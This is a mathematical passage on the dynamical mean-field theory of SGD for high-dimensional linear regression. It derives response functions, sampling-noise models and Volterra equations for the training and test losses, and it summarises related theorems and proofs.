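| $C_A(t,s)$ | $\mathbb{E}[A(t)A(s)]$, with $A=\int r\,dZ$ | covariance of the total push that a sample has exerted up to each time |
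| $\chi_r(t,s)$ | $\mathbb{E}[\partial r(t)/\partial\omega(s)]$ for $s<t$ | how a residual reacts to an earlier shift in its field |

Averages over $v$ are over the true weight $\theta^*$ and the Gaussian process $U$. Averages over $r$ are over the field $\omega$, the label noise $z$ and the clock $Z$. $C_v$ and $\chi_v$ determine the distribution of the residual process, which yields $C_A$ and $\chi_r$. These determine the distribution of the weight process, which must reproduce the same $C_v$ and $\chi_v$. Every integral runs over the past, so the functions up to time $t$ don't depend on later times. Nishiyama and Imaizumi write $R_\theta$ and $R_\ell$ for the two response functions, but this report uses $\chi$ because $R$ is the test loss.

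The quantities to predict are averages over the two processes. The training loss is $L(t) = \mathbb{E}[r(t)^2]$ and the test loss is $R(t) = C_v(t,t)+\sigma^2$. With $\theta = v+\theta^*$, the overlap is $m = \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^*]$ and the norm is $q=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$.

For the squared loss the response functions decouple from everything else. Differentiate the two processes with respect to an earlier push or shift and average over the clock, whose mean speed is 1:

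$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\chi_v(t,s) = -\chi_v(t,s) - \int_s^t\chi_r(t,s')\,\chi_v(s',s)\,ds',\qquad \chi_v(s,s)=1,$$
$$\chi_r(t,s) = -\frac1\delta\Big[\chi_v(t,s)+\int_s^t\chi_v(t,s')\,\chi_r(s',s)\,ds'\Big].$$

Neither $\tau$, the signal, nor the label noise appears in these two equations. On average, a weight's response to a perturbation therefore decays at the same rate under SGD as under gradient flow, whatever the learning rate. One can check the equations against the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the sample covariance matrix $S$. Under gradient flow the average response is the mean of $e^{-\lambda(t-s)}$ over the eigenvalues, so its second derivative at $t=s$ is the mean of $\lambda^2$. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution has mean 1 and variance $1/\delta$, so this is $1+1/\delta$. The equations give the same value, with 1 coming from the direct pull and $1/\delta$ from the memory term,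 which accounts for the spread of the eigenvalues.

The sampling noise enters through $C_A$. Write $C_r(t,s)=\mathbb{E}[r(t)r(s)]$ for the plain covariance of the residuals. From the calculation that Fan and Wang carry out for the squared loss, the rates at which a sample pushes at times $s<t$ have covariance

$$C_r(t,s) + \tau\delta\,\chi_r(t,s)\,L(s).$$

The second term is negative at short separations because an extra visit at time $s$ shrinks the residual. The random timing of the visits also adds white noise of intensity $\tau\delta L(t)$. Dividing by $\delta$ shows that each weight receives white noise of intensity $\tau L(t)$, which matches the variance we found from the count over one epoch in the previous section.

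When $\delta$ is very large, the reaction and memory terms vanish and $L$ equals $R$. The weight process reduces to a pull of strength 1 plus white noise of intensity $\tau R$. Squaring and averaging gives $de/dt = -2e+\tau R$, the one-pass equation. Both 2026 papers derive this limit, including for nonlinear models.

Gerbelot and colleagues show that the memory comes from reusing data by studying a simplified problem, gradient descent with a new random data matrix at every step. At each step, a single weight shrinks by a fixed factor and receives independent Gaussian noise, and no response function appears. With a tanh function as the loss gradient, one run with only 50 samples and 100 features followed the predicted curve almost exactly. In ordinary training $X$ stays the same, so the weights depend on every earlier multiplication by it.

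### Other losses

For a general loss, its derivative with respect to the prediction replaces the residual in every push, and most of the simplifications above disappear. The direct pull on a weight gets a time-dependent strength, the average second derivative of the loss. Adding a sample changes the other weights by an amount proportional to the push only to leading order. If the labels depend nonlinearly on $x^\top\theta^*$, a separate function has to describe how the loss derivative responds to $x^\top\theta^*$. Most importantly, the response functions no longer decouple, and they depend on the whole distribution of the clock, not only its mean and variance. SGD and its diffusion approximation can then reach different solutions. Fan and Wang trained two nonlinear models with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, for four epochs at the large learning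 rate $\eta = 3$ with single-sample batches, and continued with gradient flow. With a tanh activation, SGD and the diffusion differed during the four epochs, but their overlaps and norms converged again under gradient flow. With a sine activation the gap remained, and SGD reached a higher overlap with the true weights and a smaller norm. Their equations predicted both outcomes.

### Three models of the sampling noise

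In the cavity derivation, we did not specify how the clock $Z$ advances. Changing the batch size or the approximation changes the clock, but the rest of the system stays the same.

| | Bernoulli selection | Poisson jumps | Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| describes | SGD with batches of $bn$ samples | SGD with batches much smaller than $n$ | stochastic gradient flow |
| time | steps of length $\tau b\delta$ | continuous | continuous |
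| clock | jumps by $\tau\delta$ with probability $b$ in each step | jumps by $\tau\delta$ at rate $1/(\tau\delta)$ | $dZ = dt+\sqrt{\tau\delta}\,dW$ |
| mean speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| variance per unit of time | $\tau\delta(1-b)$ | $\tau\delta$ | $\tau\delta$ |
| theorem | Gerbelot and colleagues | Fan and Wang | Nishiyama and Imaizumi; Fan and Wang |

Mignacco and colleagues introduced the Bernoulli version in their 2020 work on Gaussian mixtures. At each step, every sample joins the batch independently with probability $b$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $b=0.1$, the batch size has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 30, and this variation is negligible in the limit. Sums over past steps replace the integrals. With $\delta=2$, $\tau=0.8$ and $b=0.1$, a step lasts 0.16 units of rescaled time and an epoch has ten steps.

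Gerbelot and colleagues define SGD with the batch gradient divided by $b$, but their limiting equations for SGD omit this factor of $1/b$. Without a penalty on the weights, the step size $\gamma$ in those equations plays the role of $\tau$.

As the batch size shrinks, an epoch takes more steps, and each step is less likely to select a given sample, so in the limit the visits to one sample form a Poisson process. Over one epoch, 37 percent of samples get no visit, 37 percent get one, 18 percent get two and 8 percent get more. Fan and Wang point out that the Poisson process comes from drawing each batch independently. Other schemes, such as going through the data in order, lead to different and usually more complicated limits, though the same techniques could be extended to them.

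The Brownian clock belongs to stochastic gradient flow, the diffusion whose drift and noise covariance match those of SGD. It has the same mean and variance as the Poisson clock, but it can move backwards, whereas the Poisson clock only advances, in whole jumps. Over one epoch, the Brownian clock's increment is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to its mean, so it is negative for about 16 percent of samples. For those samples the net push tends to increase their own error, which a visit in real SGD does only when $\tau$ exceeds 2. The difference between the clocks fades when $\tau$ is small, because one unit of rescaled time then contains many small jumps, whose sum is close to Gaussian.

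For linear regression this difference does not affect the losses, because the equations for $C_v$, $C_r$ and the two response functions involve only the mean and variance of the clock. SGD and stochastic gradient flow therefore have the same training loss, test loss, overlap and norm at any fixed learning rate. The distribution of residuals across samples does differ, because after one epoch 37 percent of the samples in SGD have had no correction of their own, whereas in stochastic gradient flow every sample has had some. Fan and Wang tested these predictions with $n = 8{,}000$, $d = 10{,}000$, single-sample batches and a learning rate of 0.8, so $\tau$ and $\delta$ both equal 0.8. Averaged over ten runs, the norm, overlap and training loss of the two methods agreed closely. The share of training samples with a prediction between $-1$ and $1$ differed by about as much as the theory predicted.

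### What the theorems say

Fan and Wang prove, for both SGD and stochastic gradient flow, that the closed system has a unique solution within a class of suitably bounded functions over any fixed number of epochs $T$. They also prove that training follows this solution as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. For any finite set of times $t_1,\dots,t_m$ up to $T$, the distribution of the vectors $(\theta_j^{t_1},\dots,\theta_j^{t_m},\theta_j^*)$ across the $d$ coordinates converges to the joint distribution of the limiting process at the same times. The same holds across the $n$ samples for the predictions $x_i^\top\theta$ at those times, together with $x_i^\top\theta^*$ and the label noise.

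The convergence is almost sure, meaning that with probability one the error tends to zero along the whole sequence of growing problems. The error is measured in the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square displacement that turns one distribution into the other. Convergence in this distance implies convergence of the average of any sufficiently smooth function that grows no faster than a square. $L$, $m$ and $q$ are such averages, so they converge, and so does $R$, which is given by a formula in $m$ and $q$.

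Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove their theorem only for stochastic gradient flow and state that they do not prove its agreement with SGD. Their convergence is also in the Wasserstein-2 distance at finitely many times, but it holds in probability, which is weaker and means that the chance of a noticeable error is small for each large problem size. For general losses, they prove uniqueness and convergence only up to some time $T_*$. A rough lower bound on $T_*$ is proportional to $\delta^2/\tau^2$, so the guarantee covers a shorter time as the noise strength grows. They expect the restriction to be an artefact of the proof, since the diffusion itself does not blow up in finite time. The restriction disappears when the noise is zero or when the loss gradient is linear in the prediction. The result therefore holds for every fixed time in linear regression, where the gradient is linear. SGD and stochastic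 gradient flow also share their correlation and response functions in linear regression, so by Fan and Wang's theorem the predicted losses apply to SGD as well.

In its current version, Fan and Wang's theorem covers SGD on the squared loss directly. It requires the first and second derivatives of the loss gradient to be bounded but lets the gradient itself grow linearly, and Fan and Wang give the squared loss as an example. For linear regression, the first derivatives are constant and the second derivatives are zero. Nishiyama and Imaizumi instead write that Fan and Wang require a bounded loss gradient, which would exclude the squared loss, whose gradient is the residual.

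Neither theorem covers runs whose number of epochs grows with the size of the problem or gives a rate of convergence. Both compare the run with its limit at a finite set of times, whereas the 2021 theorem of Paquette and colleagues controls the largest gap between the training loss and its limit over a whole time interval. But the DMFT theorems describe the full distribution of weights and predictions, and they apply to nonlinear models.

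The large-batch theorem of Gerbelot and colleagues establishes convergence in probability for a fixed number of updates on Gaussian data. It also allows momentum and correlated features.

### How the proofs go

Both 2026 proofs follow the strategy that Celentano and colleagues developed for gradient flow. They do not use the cavity argument because the small terms it drops are hard to control over infinitely many steps.

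The first stage divides time into steps of length $h$. Fan and Wang let SGD updates arrive at random, Poisson-distributed times and compute all gradients from the weights at the start of each step. They show that, after $n$ and $d$ go to infinity, the squared distance between the true weights and this approximation, divided by $d$, is at most of order $h$. The limit in $n$ and $d$ must come first, because sending $h$ to zero first would return to the original problem at finite size. The squared loss makes this stage harder because its gradient can be large on a few samples. The proof first bounds the overall size of the weights. It uses that bound to control the largest prediction on any training sample, by comparing the run with one that leaves the sample out, and then applies this sharper estimate to the weights. The comparison resembles the cavity argument but is rigorous. Nishiyama and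 Imaizumi discretize their diffusion with a standard numerical scheme and bound the error in a similar way.

The second stage rewrites the stepped dynamics as approximate message passing (AMP), a family of algorithms that multiply alternately by $X$ and $X^\top$ and subtract a correction after each multiplication. The correction cancels the effect of earlier multiplications by the same matrix, so the iterates are asymptotically Gaussian, with covariances given by a simple recursion. SGD has no such correction, but one can write its steps as functions of AMP iterates by adding the cancelled terms back. These terms become the reaction and memory terms of the DMFT system, and the recursion for the covariances becomes the self-consistency conditions in discrete time. For the diffusion, Nishiyama and Imaizumi first have to truncate the random increments, because the existing AMP theorems do not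 apply directly to unbounded ones.

In the last stage $h$ goes to zero, and the proof must show that the discrete solutions converge to the unique solution of the continuous equations. A solution is a fixed point of the map that goes from the functions of the weights to those of the residuals and back. Both papers measure distances between functions with a factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ that discounts late times. For large enough $\lambda$ the map is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point.

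Sampling noise causes a difficulty that gradient flow does not have. Differentiating an integral over the clock gives the response of a residual to a shift at time $s$, but the result contains the clock's speed at $s$, which is undefined for a jumping or Brownian clock. Fan and Wang avoid this by defining the response through its effect on a whole path of shifts, whose integral over the clock is well defined. Nishiyama and Imaizumi use Gaussian integration by parts to turn the ill-defined term into an ordinary average containing the second derivative of the loss gradient. For the squared loss, that derivative is zero, and the clock enters the average response only through its mean speed.

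Gerbelot and colleagues prove the discrete equations without AMP. At each step they condition the Gaussian matrix $X$ on the earlier iterations. The part of $X$ determined by those iterations lies along finitely many directions and produces the memory terms, while the rest behaves like a fresh Gaussian matrix and produces the Gaussian forces. They note a parallel with the cavity method, which splits the samples and the weights into a part along one chosen direction and a part orthogonal to it. Their method does not extend to small batches as it stands, because it treats a fixed number of updates, while the number of small-batch updates in an epoch grows with $n$.

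## Reducing the mean-field equations to Volterra equations for losses, overlap and norm

The mean-field system has four unknown functions, each of two times. For the squared loss it reduces to a single equation for the training loss $L(t)$, and the test loss, the overlap and the norm then follow by integration. The result needs only averages over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution $\mu$:

$$K_k(u) = \int x^k e^{-xu}\,d\mu(x),\qquad H_k(t) = K_k(2t).$$

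In terms of these, Nishiyama and Imaizumi obtained

$$L(t) = L_0(t) + \tau\int_0^t H_2(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds,\qquad R(t) = R_0(t) + \tau\int_0^t H_1(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds ,$$

where $L_0$ and $R_0$ are the losses under gradient flow,

$$L_0(t) = \rho^2H_1(t) + \sigma^2\Big[1-\frac{1-H_0(t)}{\delta}\Big],\qquad R_0(t) = \rho^2H_0(t) + \sigma^2\big[1+\Phi(t)\big].$$

The function $\Phi(t) = \frac1\delta\int\frac{(1-e^{-xt})^2}{x}\,d\mu(x)$ is the test error that comes from fitting the label noise, per unit of noise variance.

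The equation for $L$ is a Volterra equation with memory kernel $\tau H_2$. Substituting $\tau = \gamma/\delta$ and $t = \gamma s$ gives the 2021 equation of Paquette and colleagues. The equation for $R$ contains only $L$ under its integral, so $R$ can be computed from $L$ with one more integration.

### The response functions

The coefficients in the equations for the two response functions do not change with time, so $\chi_v(t,s)$ and $\chi_r(t,s)$ depend only on the gap $u = t-s$. The Laplace transform, $\hat f(p) = \int_0^\infty e^{-pu}f(u)\,du$, turns the memory integrals into products. Write $G(p)$ for the transform of $\chi_v$ and $J(p)$ for that of $\chi_r$. The two equations become

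$$pG - 1 = -G - JG,\qquad J = -\frac1\delta\,(G + GJ).$$

The equation for $J$ gives $1+J = 1/(1+G/\delta)$, and substituting this into the equation for $G$ leaves

$$G(p) = \frac{1}{p + \dfrac{1}{1+G(p)/\delta}} .$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur equation of random matrix theory. It is quadratic in $G$, and its positive solution for $p>0$ is $G(p) = \int\frac{d\mu(x)}{x+p}$. Since $1/(x+p)$ is the transform of $e^{-xu}$, the response functions are

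$$\chi_v(u) = K_0(u),\qquad \chi_r(u) = -\frac{1}{\delta}K_1(u).$$

The cavity argument gives the spectrum of the sample covariance matrix without using eigenvalues, and $\chi_v$ is exactly the average response under gradient flow.

Only the zero eigenvalues contribute at long time separations, so $\chi_v$ falls to zero if $\delta \ge 1$ but levels off at $1-\delta$ if there are fewer samples than features. With half as many samples as features, half of any perturbation to a weight remains permanently. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, found the same plateau using a DMFT treatment of linear regression and interpreted it as a persistent memory of the initialization.

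### The overlap

The process for one weight error is linear, with initial value $-\theta^*$ and a Gaussian force whose running total is $U$. Its solution is therefore the response to each of these inputs added up:

$$v(t) = -K_0(t)\,\theta^* + \int_0^t K_0(t-s)\,dU(s).$$

Adding $\theta^*$ gives the learned weight, a shrunken copy $(1-K_0(t))\,\theta^*$ of the true weight plus an independent Gaussian error. The error has mean zero, so multiplying by $\theta^*$ and averaging gives the overlap,

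$$m(t) = \rho^2\,\big(1-K_0(t)\big).$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\sigma^2$ appears in it. The SGD update is linear in the weights, so the weight vector averaged over the random choice of batches follows plain gradient descent on the full training set, even at finite size. In high dimensions, the scatter that the batches add around this average has almost no component along $\theta^*$. Two runs with different learning rates therefore have the same overlap at the same rescaled time, even if their losses differ widely. At $\delta = 2$, the overlap is $0.36\rho^2$ at $t=0.5$ and $0.55\rho^2$ at $t=1$. For $\delta<1$ it never exceeds $\delta\rho^2$.

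### How sampling noise reaches the residuals

The noise enters through the irregular part of each sample's clock, $\bar Z(t) = Z(t) - t$, which has mean zero and variance $\tau\delta$ per unit of time. Let $f = \omega - z$ be the Gaussian field on a sample minus its label noise. The equation for the residual is linear, and Fan and Wang solve it by a standard formula for Volterra equations, which in the present notation reads

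$$r(t) = f(t) + \int_0^t\chi_r(t-s)f(s)\,ds + \int_0^t\chi_r(t-s)\,r(s)\,d\bar Z(s).$$

Sampling noise affects the mean square of $r$ in two ways. The last integral is the effect of the sample's own visit times, since training visits the sample earlier or later than average and its residual shifts accordingly. Irregular visits to all the samples also make the weights fluctuate, which increases the variance of the field $\omega$ and therefore of $f$.

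To add up the two effects, take the Laplace transform of the covariances in both of their times, with variables $p$ and $p'$, and write $G'$ and $J'$ for $G(p')$ and $J(p')$. Let $\Lambda = \int_0^\infty e^{-(p+p')s}L(s)\,ds$, which measures the strength of the noise through the training loss. The residual equation gives

$$\hat C_r = (1+J)(1+J')\Big(\hat C_v + \frac{\sigma^2}{pp'}\Big) + \tau\delta\,JJ'\Lambda ,$$

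in which the last term comes from the sample's own clock. The weight equation, with the covariance of the pushes from the previous section, gives

$$\hat C_v = \rho^2GG' + GG'\Big[\frac{\hat C_r}{\delta} + \tau(1+J+J')\Lambda\Big].$$

Inside the square bracket, the 1 is the white-noise part of that covariance, and $J$ and $J'$ come from its term with $\chi_r$. Now substitute $\hat C_r$ into the equation for $\hat C_v$. The own-clock term contributes exactly the missing $JJ'$, and the bracket multiplying $\tau\Lambda$ becomes

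$$1 + J + J' + JJ' = (1+J)(1+J').$$

The equation for $J$ also says that $G(1+J) = -\delta J$, so everything collapses to

$$\hat C_v\,(1-\delta JJ') = \rho^2GG' + \delta JJ'\,\frac{\sigma^2}{pp'} + \tau\delta^2JJ'\Lambda .$$

What remains is to divide by $1-\delta JJ'$ and recognise the quotients. Eliminating $G$ from the response equations gives $1/J+\delta J = -1-\delta(1+p)$. Subtracting the same relation at $p'$, and using $J = -\frac1\delta\int\frac{x}{x+p}\,d\mu$, one finds

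$$\frac{\delta JJ'}{1-\delta JJ'} = \frac1\delta\int\frac{x\,d\mu(x)}{(x+p)(x+p')},\qquad \frac{GG'}{1-\delta JJ'} = \int\frac{d\mu(x)}{(x+p)(x+p')} .$$

The function $1/((x+p)(x+p'))$ is the transform of $e^{-x(t+t')}$. Dividing it by $pp'$ integrates over both times, which produces the factor $(1-e^{-xt})/x$ for each of them. Multiplying it by $\Lambda$ starts the decay at each past time $s$ with weight $L(s)$. At equal times, then,

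$$C_v(t,t) = \rho^2H_0(t) + \sigma^2\Phi(t) + \tau\int_0^tH_1(t-s)L(s)\,ds ,$$

and adding $\sigma^2$ gives the formula for $R$.

For the training loss, put this $\hat C_v$ back into the equation for $\hat C_r$. The noise now appears both in $\hat C_v$ and in the own-clock term, and the same relations combine the two contributions:

$$(1+J)(1+J')\int\frac{x\,d\mu(x)}{(x+p)(x+p')} + \delta JJ' = \int\frac{x^2\,d\mu(x)}{(x+p)(x+p')} .$$

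The right-hand side is the transform of $K_2(t+t')$, so the kernel for the training loss is $\tau H_2$, which is simpler than the kernel either route gives alone.

At zero lag, the kernel equals $\tau H_2(0) = \tau(1+1/\delta)$, because the second moment of $\mu$ is $1+1/\delta$. A direct calculation with single-sample batches gives the same value. An update draws sample $i$ with probability $1/n$ and then changes its residual by $-\tau r_i$, which adds $\tau^2r_i^2/n$ to the mean square. An update that draws another sample $l$ changes $r_i$ by $-\tau\,x_i^\top x_l\,r_l$, which adds $\tau^2L/d$. Each update lasts $\tau/d$ in rescaled time, so noise raises the training loss at rate $\tau L(1+1/\delta)$, where the $1/\delta$ comes from each sample's own clock and the 1 from the weights. At $\delta=2$, the own clock accounts for a third of the immediate effect of sampling noise on the training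 loss. The test loss has no such part because training never draws a fresh sample, so its kernel starts at $\tau H_1(0)=\tau$.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi instead discretise time, so that the response functions become triangular matrices. They then remove the random processes by Gaussian integration by parts and return to continuous time before taking transforms. They solve the noiseless equations first, then add the effect of $\tau$.

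If the learning rate varies during training and $t$ is the sum of $\eta_k/d$ over the updates so far, the response functions stay the same and the noise strength moves inside the integrals as $\tau(s)$. The equation for $L$ becomes $L(t) = L_0(t)+\int_0^t\tau(s)H_2(t-s)L(s)\,ds$. The integral equations of Fan and Wang already allow for such a schedule.

### Where the norm comes from

Since $R = q-2m+\rho^2+\sigma^2$, the norm follows from the test loss and the overlap:

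$$q(t) = \rho^2\int(1-e^{-xt})^2d\mu(x) + \sigma^2\Phi(t) + \tau\int_0^tH_1(t-s)L(s)\,ds .$$

Gradient flow produces the first two terms, and sampling noise adds the third, which is nonnegative. At any $t$, SGD therefore has a larger norm than gradient flow and the same overlap. The component that noise adds to the weights is orthogonal to $\theta^*$, and it raises the test loss by the amount it adds to $q$.

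We can now write explicit formulas for the two parts of the excess test loss, missing signal and useless weight. The missing signal is $(\rho-m/\rho)^2 = \rho^2K_0(t)^2$. The useless weight has three causes, which the table lists separately. The last column is for a run with $\delta=2$, $\tau=0.8$, $\rho^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$ at $t=1$, about five eighths of the way through the first epoch.

| Part of the test loss | Formula | Value at $t=1$ |
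|---|---|---|
| label noise on the fresh sample | $\sigma^2$ | 0.250 |
| missing signal | $\rho^2K_0(t)^2$ | 0.205 |
| useless weight from uneven learning speeds | $\rho^2\,(H_0(t)-K_0(t)^2)$ | 0.063 |
| useless weight from fitting the label noise | $\sigma^2\Phi(t)$ | 0.040 |
| useless weight from sampling noise | $\tau\int_0^tH_1(t-s)L(s)\,ds$ | 0.192 |

The total is 0.75, compared with 0.56 for gradient flow. The training loss at the same time is about 0.50, the overlap 0.55 and the norm 0.59.

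The entry for uneven learning speeds would remain even with noiseless labels and no sampling noise. The difference $H_0-K_0^2$ is the variance of $e^{-xt}$ over the spectrum. At $t=1$ training has learned most of the signal along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and little of it along the others, so the learned vector and $\theta^*$ point in different directions. For $\delta>1$ the entry decays to zero as training learns the slow directions. For $\delta<1$ it tends to $\rho^2\delta(1-\delta)$, because training never learns the directions with eigenvalue zero.

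If training starts from random weights instead of zero, and these are independent of $\theta^*$ with mean zero and variance $\rho_0^2$, then $\rho^2+\rho_0^2$ replaces $\rho^2$ in $L_0$ and $R_0$. The overlap is unchanged. When $\delta<1$, the random initialization contributes a term $(1-\delta)\rho_0^2$ to the test loss that training never removes.

### Why only the mean and variance of the clock matter

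The derivation used very little about the clock. Its irregular part has mean zero and does not depend on the field or the label noise, so the cross terms between the two vanish when one squares the residual. The square of the remaining noise integral obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\int_0^t\chi_r(t-s)\,r(s)\,d\bar Z(s)\Big)^2\Big] = \tau\delta\int_0^t\chi_r(t-s)^2\,L(s)\,ds ,$$

which holds for the Poisson clock of SGD as well as for the Brownian clock of stochastic gradient flow. The Poisson clock has skewed increments and the Brownian clock does not, but skewness would only show up in higher powers of the residual. The squared loss never asks for them. This is why SGD and stochastic gradient flow have the same losses.

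This agreement does not require the penalty on the weights to be quadratic. The clock affects the weight process only through the covariance of the pushes and the response $\chi_r$, and the squared loss determines both in the same way for either clock. Fan and Wang conclude that the losses and overlaps of SGD and stochastic gradient flow coincide in linear regression with any penalty that acts on each weight separately. But with a non-quadratic penalty the weight process is not linear, and the explicit formulas in $\mu$ no longer apply.

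Their equations for the squared loss also allow $y$ to be a smooth nonlinear function of $x^\top\theta^*$ and noise. Only second moments enter the equations, so the loss curves are the same as for a linear rule with true weights $c\,\theta^*$, where $c = \mathbb{E}[y\,x^\top\theta^*]/\rho^2$, and label noise of variance $\mathbb{E}[y^2]-c^2\rho^2$. For example, $y=\sin(x^\top\theta^*)$ with $\rho^2=1$ gives a signal variance of $c^2\rho^2=0.368$ and a label noise variance of 0.064. These labels contain no randomness given the features, but the linear model cannot represent the nonlinear part of the sine, so that part acts as label noise.

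If the features are Gaussian, SGD and stochastic gradient flow also agree on every measure of test error. This is because the prediction on a fresh sample and the value $x^\top\theta^*$ are then jointly Gaussian, with a covariance made up of $m$, $q$ and $\rho^2$, and any test error is a function of these numbers.

### A penalty on the weights

Ridge regression adds $\frac{\nu}{2d}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training objective, where $\nu$ is the ridge strength ($\lambda$ in Nishiyama and Imaizumi). Each update then also shrinks the weights by the fraction $\eta\nu/d$. The strength $\nu$ equals the weight-decay coefficient in ordinary software if the features are standardised and the loss includes the factor $1/2$. If the library's loss omits that factor, the coefficient is $2\nu$.

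The penalty makes every response decay faster, so that $e^{-(x+\nu)u}$ replaces $e^{-xu}$, and the kernels become

$$H_k(t) = \int x^ke^{-2(x+\nu)t}\,d\mu(x).$$

The penalty also pulls the weights towards zero and not towards $\theta^*$, so part of the signal stays unlearned. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $x$, the unlearned fraction is

$$g_x(t) = \frac{\nu + x\,e^{-(x+\nu)t}}{x+\nu},$$

which starts at 1 and ends at $\nu/(x+\nu)$. The Volterra equations for $L$ and $R$ keep their form, with

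$$L_0(t) = \rho^2\int x\,g_x(t)^2\,d\mu(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\int g_x(t)^2\,d\mu(x) + \Big(1-\frac1\delta\Big)\sigma^2 ,$$
$$R_0(t) = \rho^2\int g_x(t)^2\,d\mu(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\int\frac{x\,(1-e^{-(x+\nu)t})^2}{(x+\nu)^2}\,d\mu(x) + \sigma^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared error on the training set, without the penalty. The overlap is $m(t) = \rho^2\int(1-g_x(t))\,d\mu(x)$. Sampling noise again does not affect it, and the norm follows from $R$ and $m$ as before. Setting $\nu=0$ gives $g_x = e^{-xt}$ and the earlier formulas. A positive $\nu$ helps most with small eigenvalues, where the factor $1/x$ in the label-noise term would otherwise let the fitted noise grow large.

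### Two limits

As $\tau$ tends to zero at a fixed $t$, the integrals vanish and the losses become $L_0$ and $R_0$. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) has equations with the same structure, in which a convolution represents the SGD noise and vanishes when the noise does.

Li and Goldenfeld provide an independent check on $L_0$ and $R_0$ at late times. In the present notation, their final errors for $\delta>1$ are $\sigma^2/(1-1/\delta)$ on fresh data and $\sigma^2(1-1/\delta)$ on the training set. The formulas above give the same values because $\int d\mu(x)/x = \delta/(\delta-1)$. For $\delta<1$ and zero initialization, both calculations give a final test loss of $\rho^2(1-\delta)+\sigma^2/(1-\delta)$ and a training loss of zero. Their simulations with 1,000 samples, averaged over ten runs, closely matched their curves. The batches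 held half the data on average, and each visit to a sample removed a tenth of its error, so the comparison involved little sampling noise.

Both expressions for the final test loss diverge at $\delta=1$, where there are as many samples as features. The test loss is still finite at any finite time $t$, because the factor $(1-e^{-xt})^2$ in $\Phi(t)$ suppresses the contribution of eigenvalues below about $1/t$. At $\delta=1$ the density of $\mu$ near zero is about $1/(\pi\sqrt x)$, so $R_0$ grows like $0.66\,\sigma^2\sqrt t$. With noisy labels, the test loss under gradient flow therefore keeps increasing with longer training.

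The other limit is $\delta\to\infty$, again at a fixed $t$. All eigenvalues move to 1, so every $H_k(t)$ becomes $e^{-2t}$. The label-noise term $\Phi(t)$ vanishes, and the two losses coincide:

$$R(t) = \rho^2e^{-2t}+\sigma^2+\tau\int_0^te^{-2(t-s)}R(s)\,ds .$$

Differentiating recovers the one-pass equation, $de/dt = -(2-\tau)\,e+\tau\sigma^2$ for the excess test loss $e = R-\sigma^2$, and its solution is

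$$e(t) = \rho^2e^{-(2-\tau)t}+\frac{\tau\sigma^2}{2-\tau}\big(1-e^{-(2-\tau)t}\big).$$

In the same limit $m = \rho^2(1-e^{-t})$ and

$$q = \rho^2\big(1-2e^{-t}+e^{-(2-\tau)t}\big)+\frac{\tau\sigma^2}{2-\tau}\big(1-e^{-(2-\tau)t}\big).$$

Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive these formulas from the memoryless weight process, whose density obeys a partial differential equation that other researchers derived for online SGD in 2017. For $\tau<2$ the overlap converges to its ideal value $\rho^2$, while the excess loss converges to $\tau\sigma^2/(2-\tau)$, which is about 0.17 when $\tau=0.8$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$.

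At $\delta=2$ the one-pass limit is inaccurate within the first epoch. For the run in the table, the one-pass formula gives a test loss of 0.67 at $t=1$, while the Volterra equations give 0.75. By then SGD has made $0.625n$ draws but used only about $0.465n$ different samples, so about a quarter of its draws repeated samples whose error it had already mostly removed.

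## Deriving the same Volterra equation from the eigenvalues of the data

The mean-field derivation follows one typical weight and one typical residual. An older derivation, which Paquette and colleagues published in 2021, follows the error of the weights along the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix $S$. Each direction has its own learning speed and affects the others only through the total training loss, so summing over the directions gives the Volterra equation for $L$. The method also suits correlated features, because it takes the eigenvalues of the data as given rather than deriving them from independent entries.

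### The error in rotated coordinates

The singular value decomposition splits the data matrix into simple pieces, one for each direction:

$$X = \sqrt{\delta}\,\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\;a_j\,b_j^\top .$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $S$. The vectors $b_j$ are its eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of weights. The unit vector $a_j$ has one entry per sample, and $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly sample $i$ takes part in direction $j$. Let $c_j = b_j^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$ be the component of the weight error along direction $j$. A rotation preserves lengths, so the excess test loss is

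$$e = \frac1d\sum_j c_j^2 ,$$

and without label noise the training loss is the same sum with weights $\lambda_j$:

$$L = \frac1d\sum_j \lambda_j\,c_j^2 .$$

Take single-sample batches. An update that draws sample $i$ moves the weights by $-\tau x_i r_i$, and $b_j^\top x_i = \sqrt{\delta\lambda_j}\,a_{ij}$, so

$$\Delta c_j = -\tau\sqrt{\delta\lambda_j}\;a_{ij}\,r_i .$$

To turn such jumps into rates of change, Paquette and colleagues let the updates arrive at random moments, as a Poisson process with an average of $d/\tau$ arrivals per unit of rescaled time. The algorithm is unchanged except for the times assigned to its updates. With $n = 10{,}000$, the number of updates in three epochs then has mean 30,000 and standard deviation 173, a relative fluctuation of about 0.6 percent, which vanishes as $n$ grows. The visits to each sample form a Poisson process, independent of the visits to other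 samples. These processes are the sample clocks of the mean-field equations, and they are exact even at finite size.

Averaging $\Delta c_j$ over the random sample and multiplying by the arrival rate gives the drift of a component,

$$-\lambda_j c_j + \sqrt{\lambda_j/\delta}\;\zeta_j ,\qquad \zeta_j = a_j^\top z ,$$

which is gradient flow written in rotated coordinates. The losses depend on squares, however, and the square of a jump does not average to zero. The drift of $c_j^2$ is

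$$-2\lambda_j c_j^2 + 2\sqrt{\lambda_j/\delta}\;\zeta_j c_j + \tau\lambda_j\sum_{i=1}^n a_{ij}^2\,r_i^2 .$$

The last sum is a weighted average of the squared residuals, because the weights $a_{ij}^2$ add up to 1. If the large weights do not fall on samples with unusually large or small residuals, it equals the plain average, which is the training loss. The drift of the squared component then becomes

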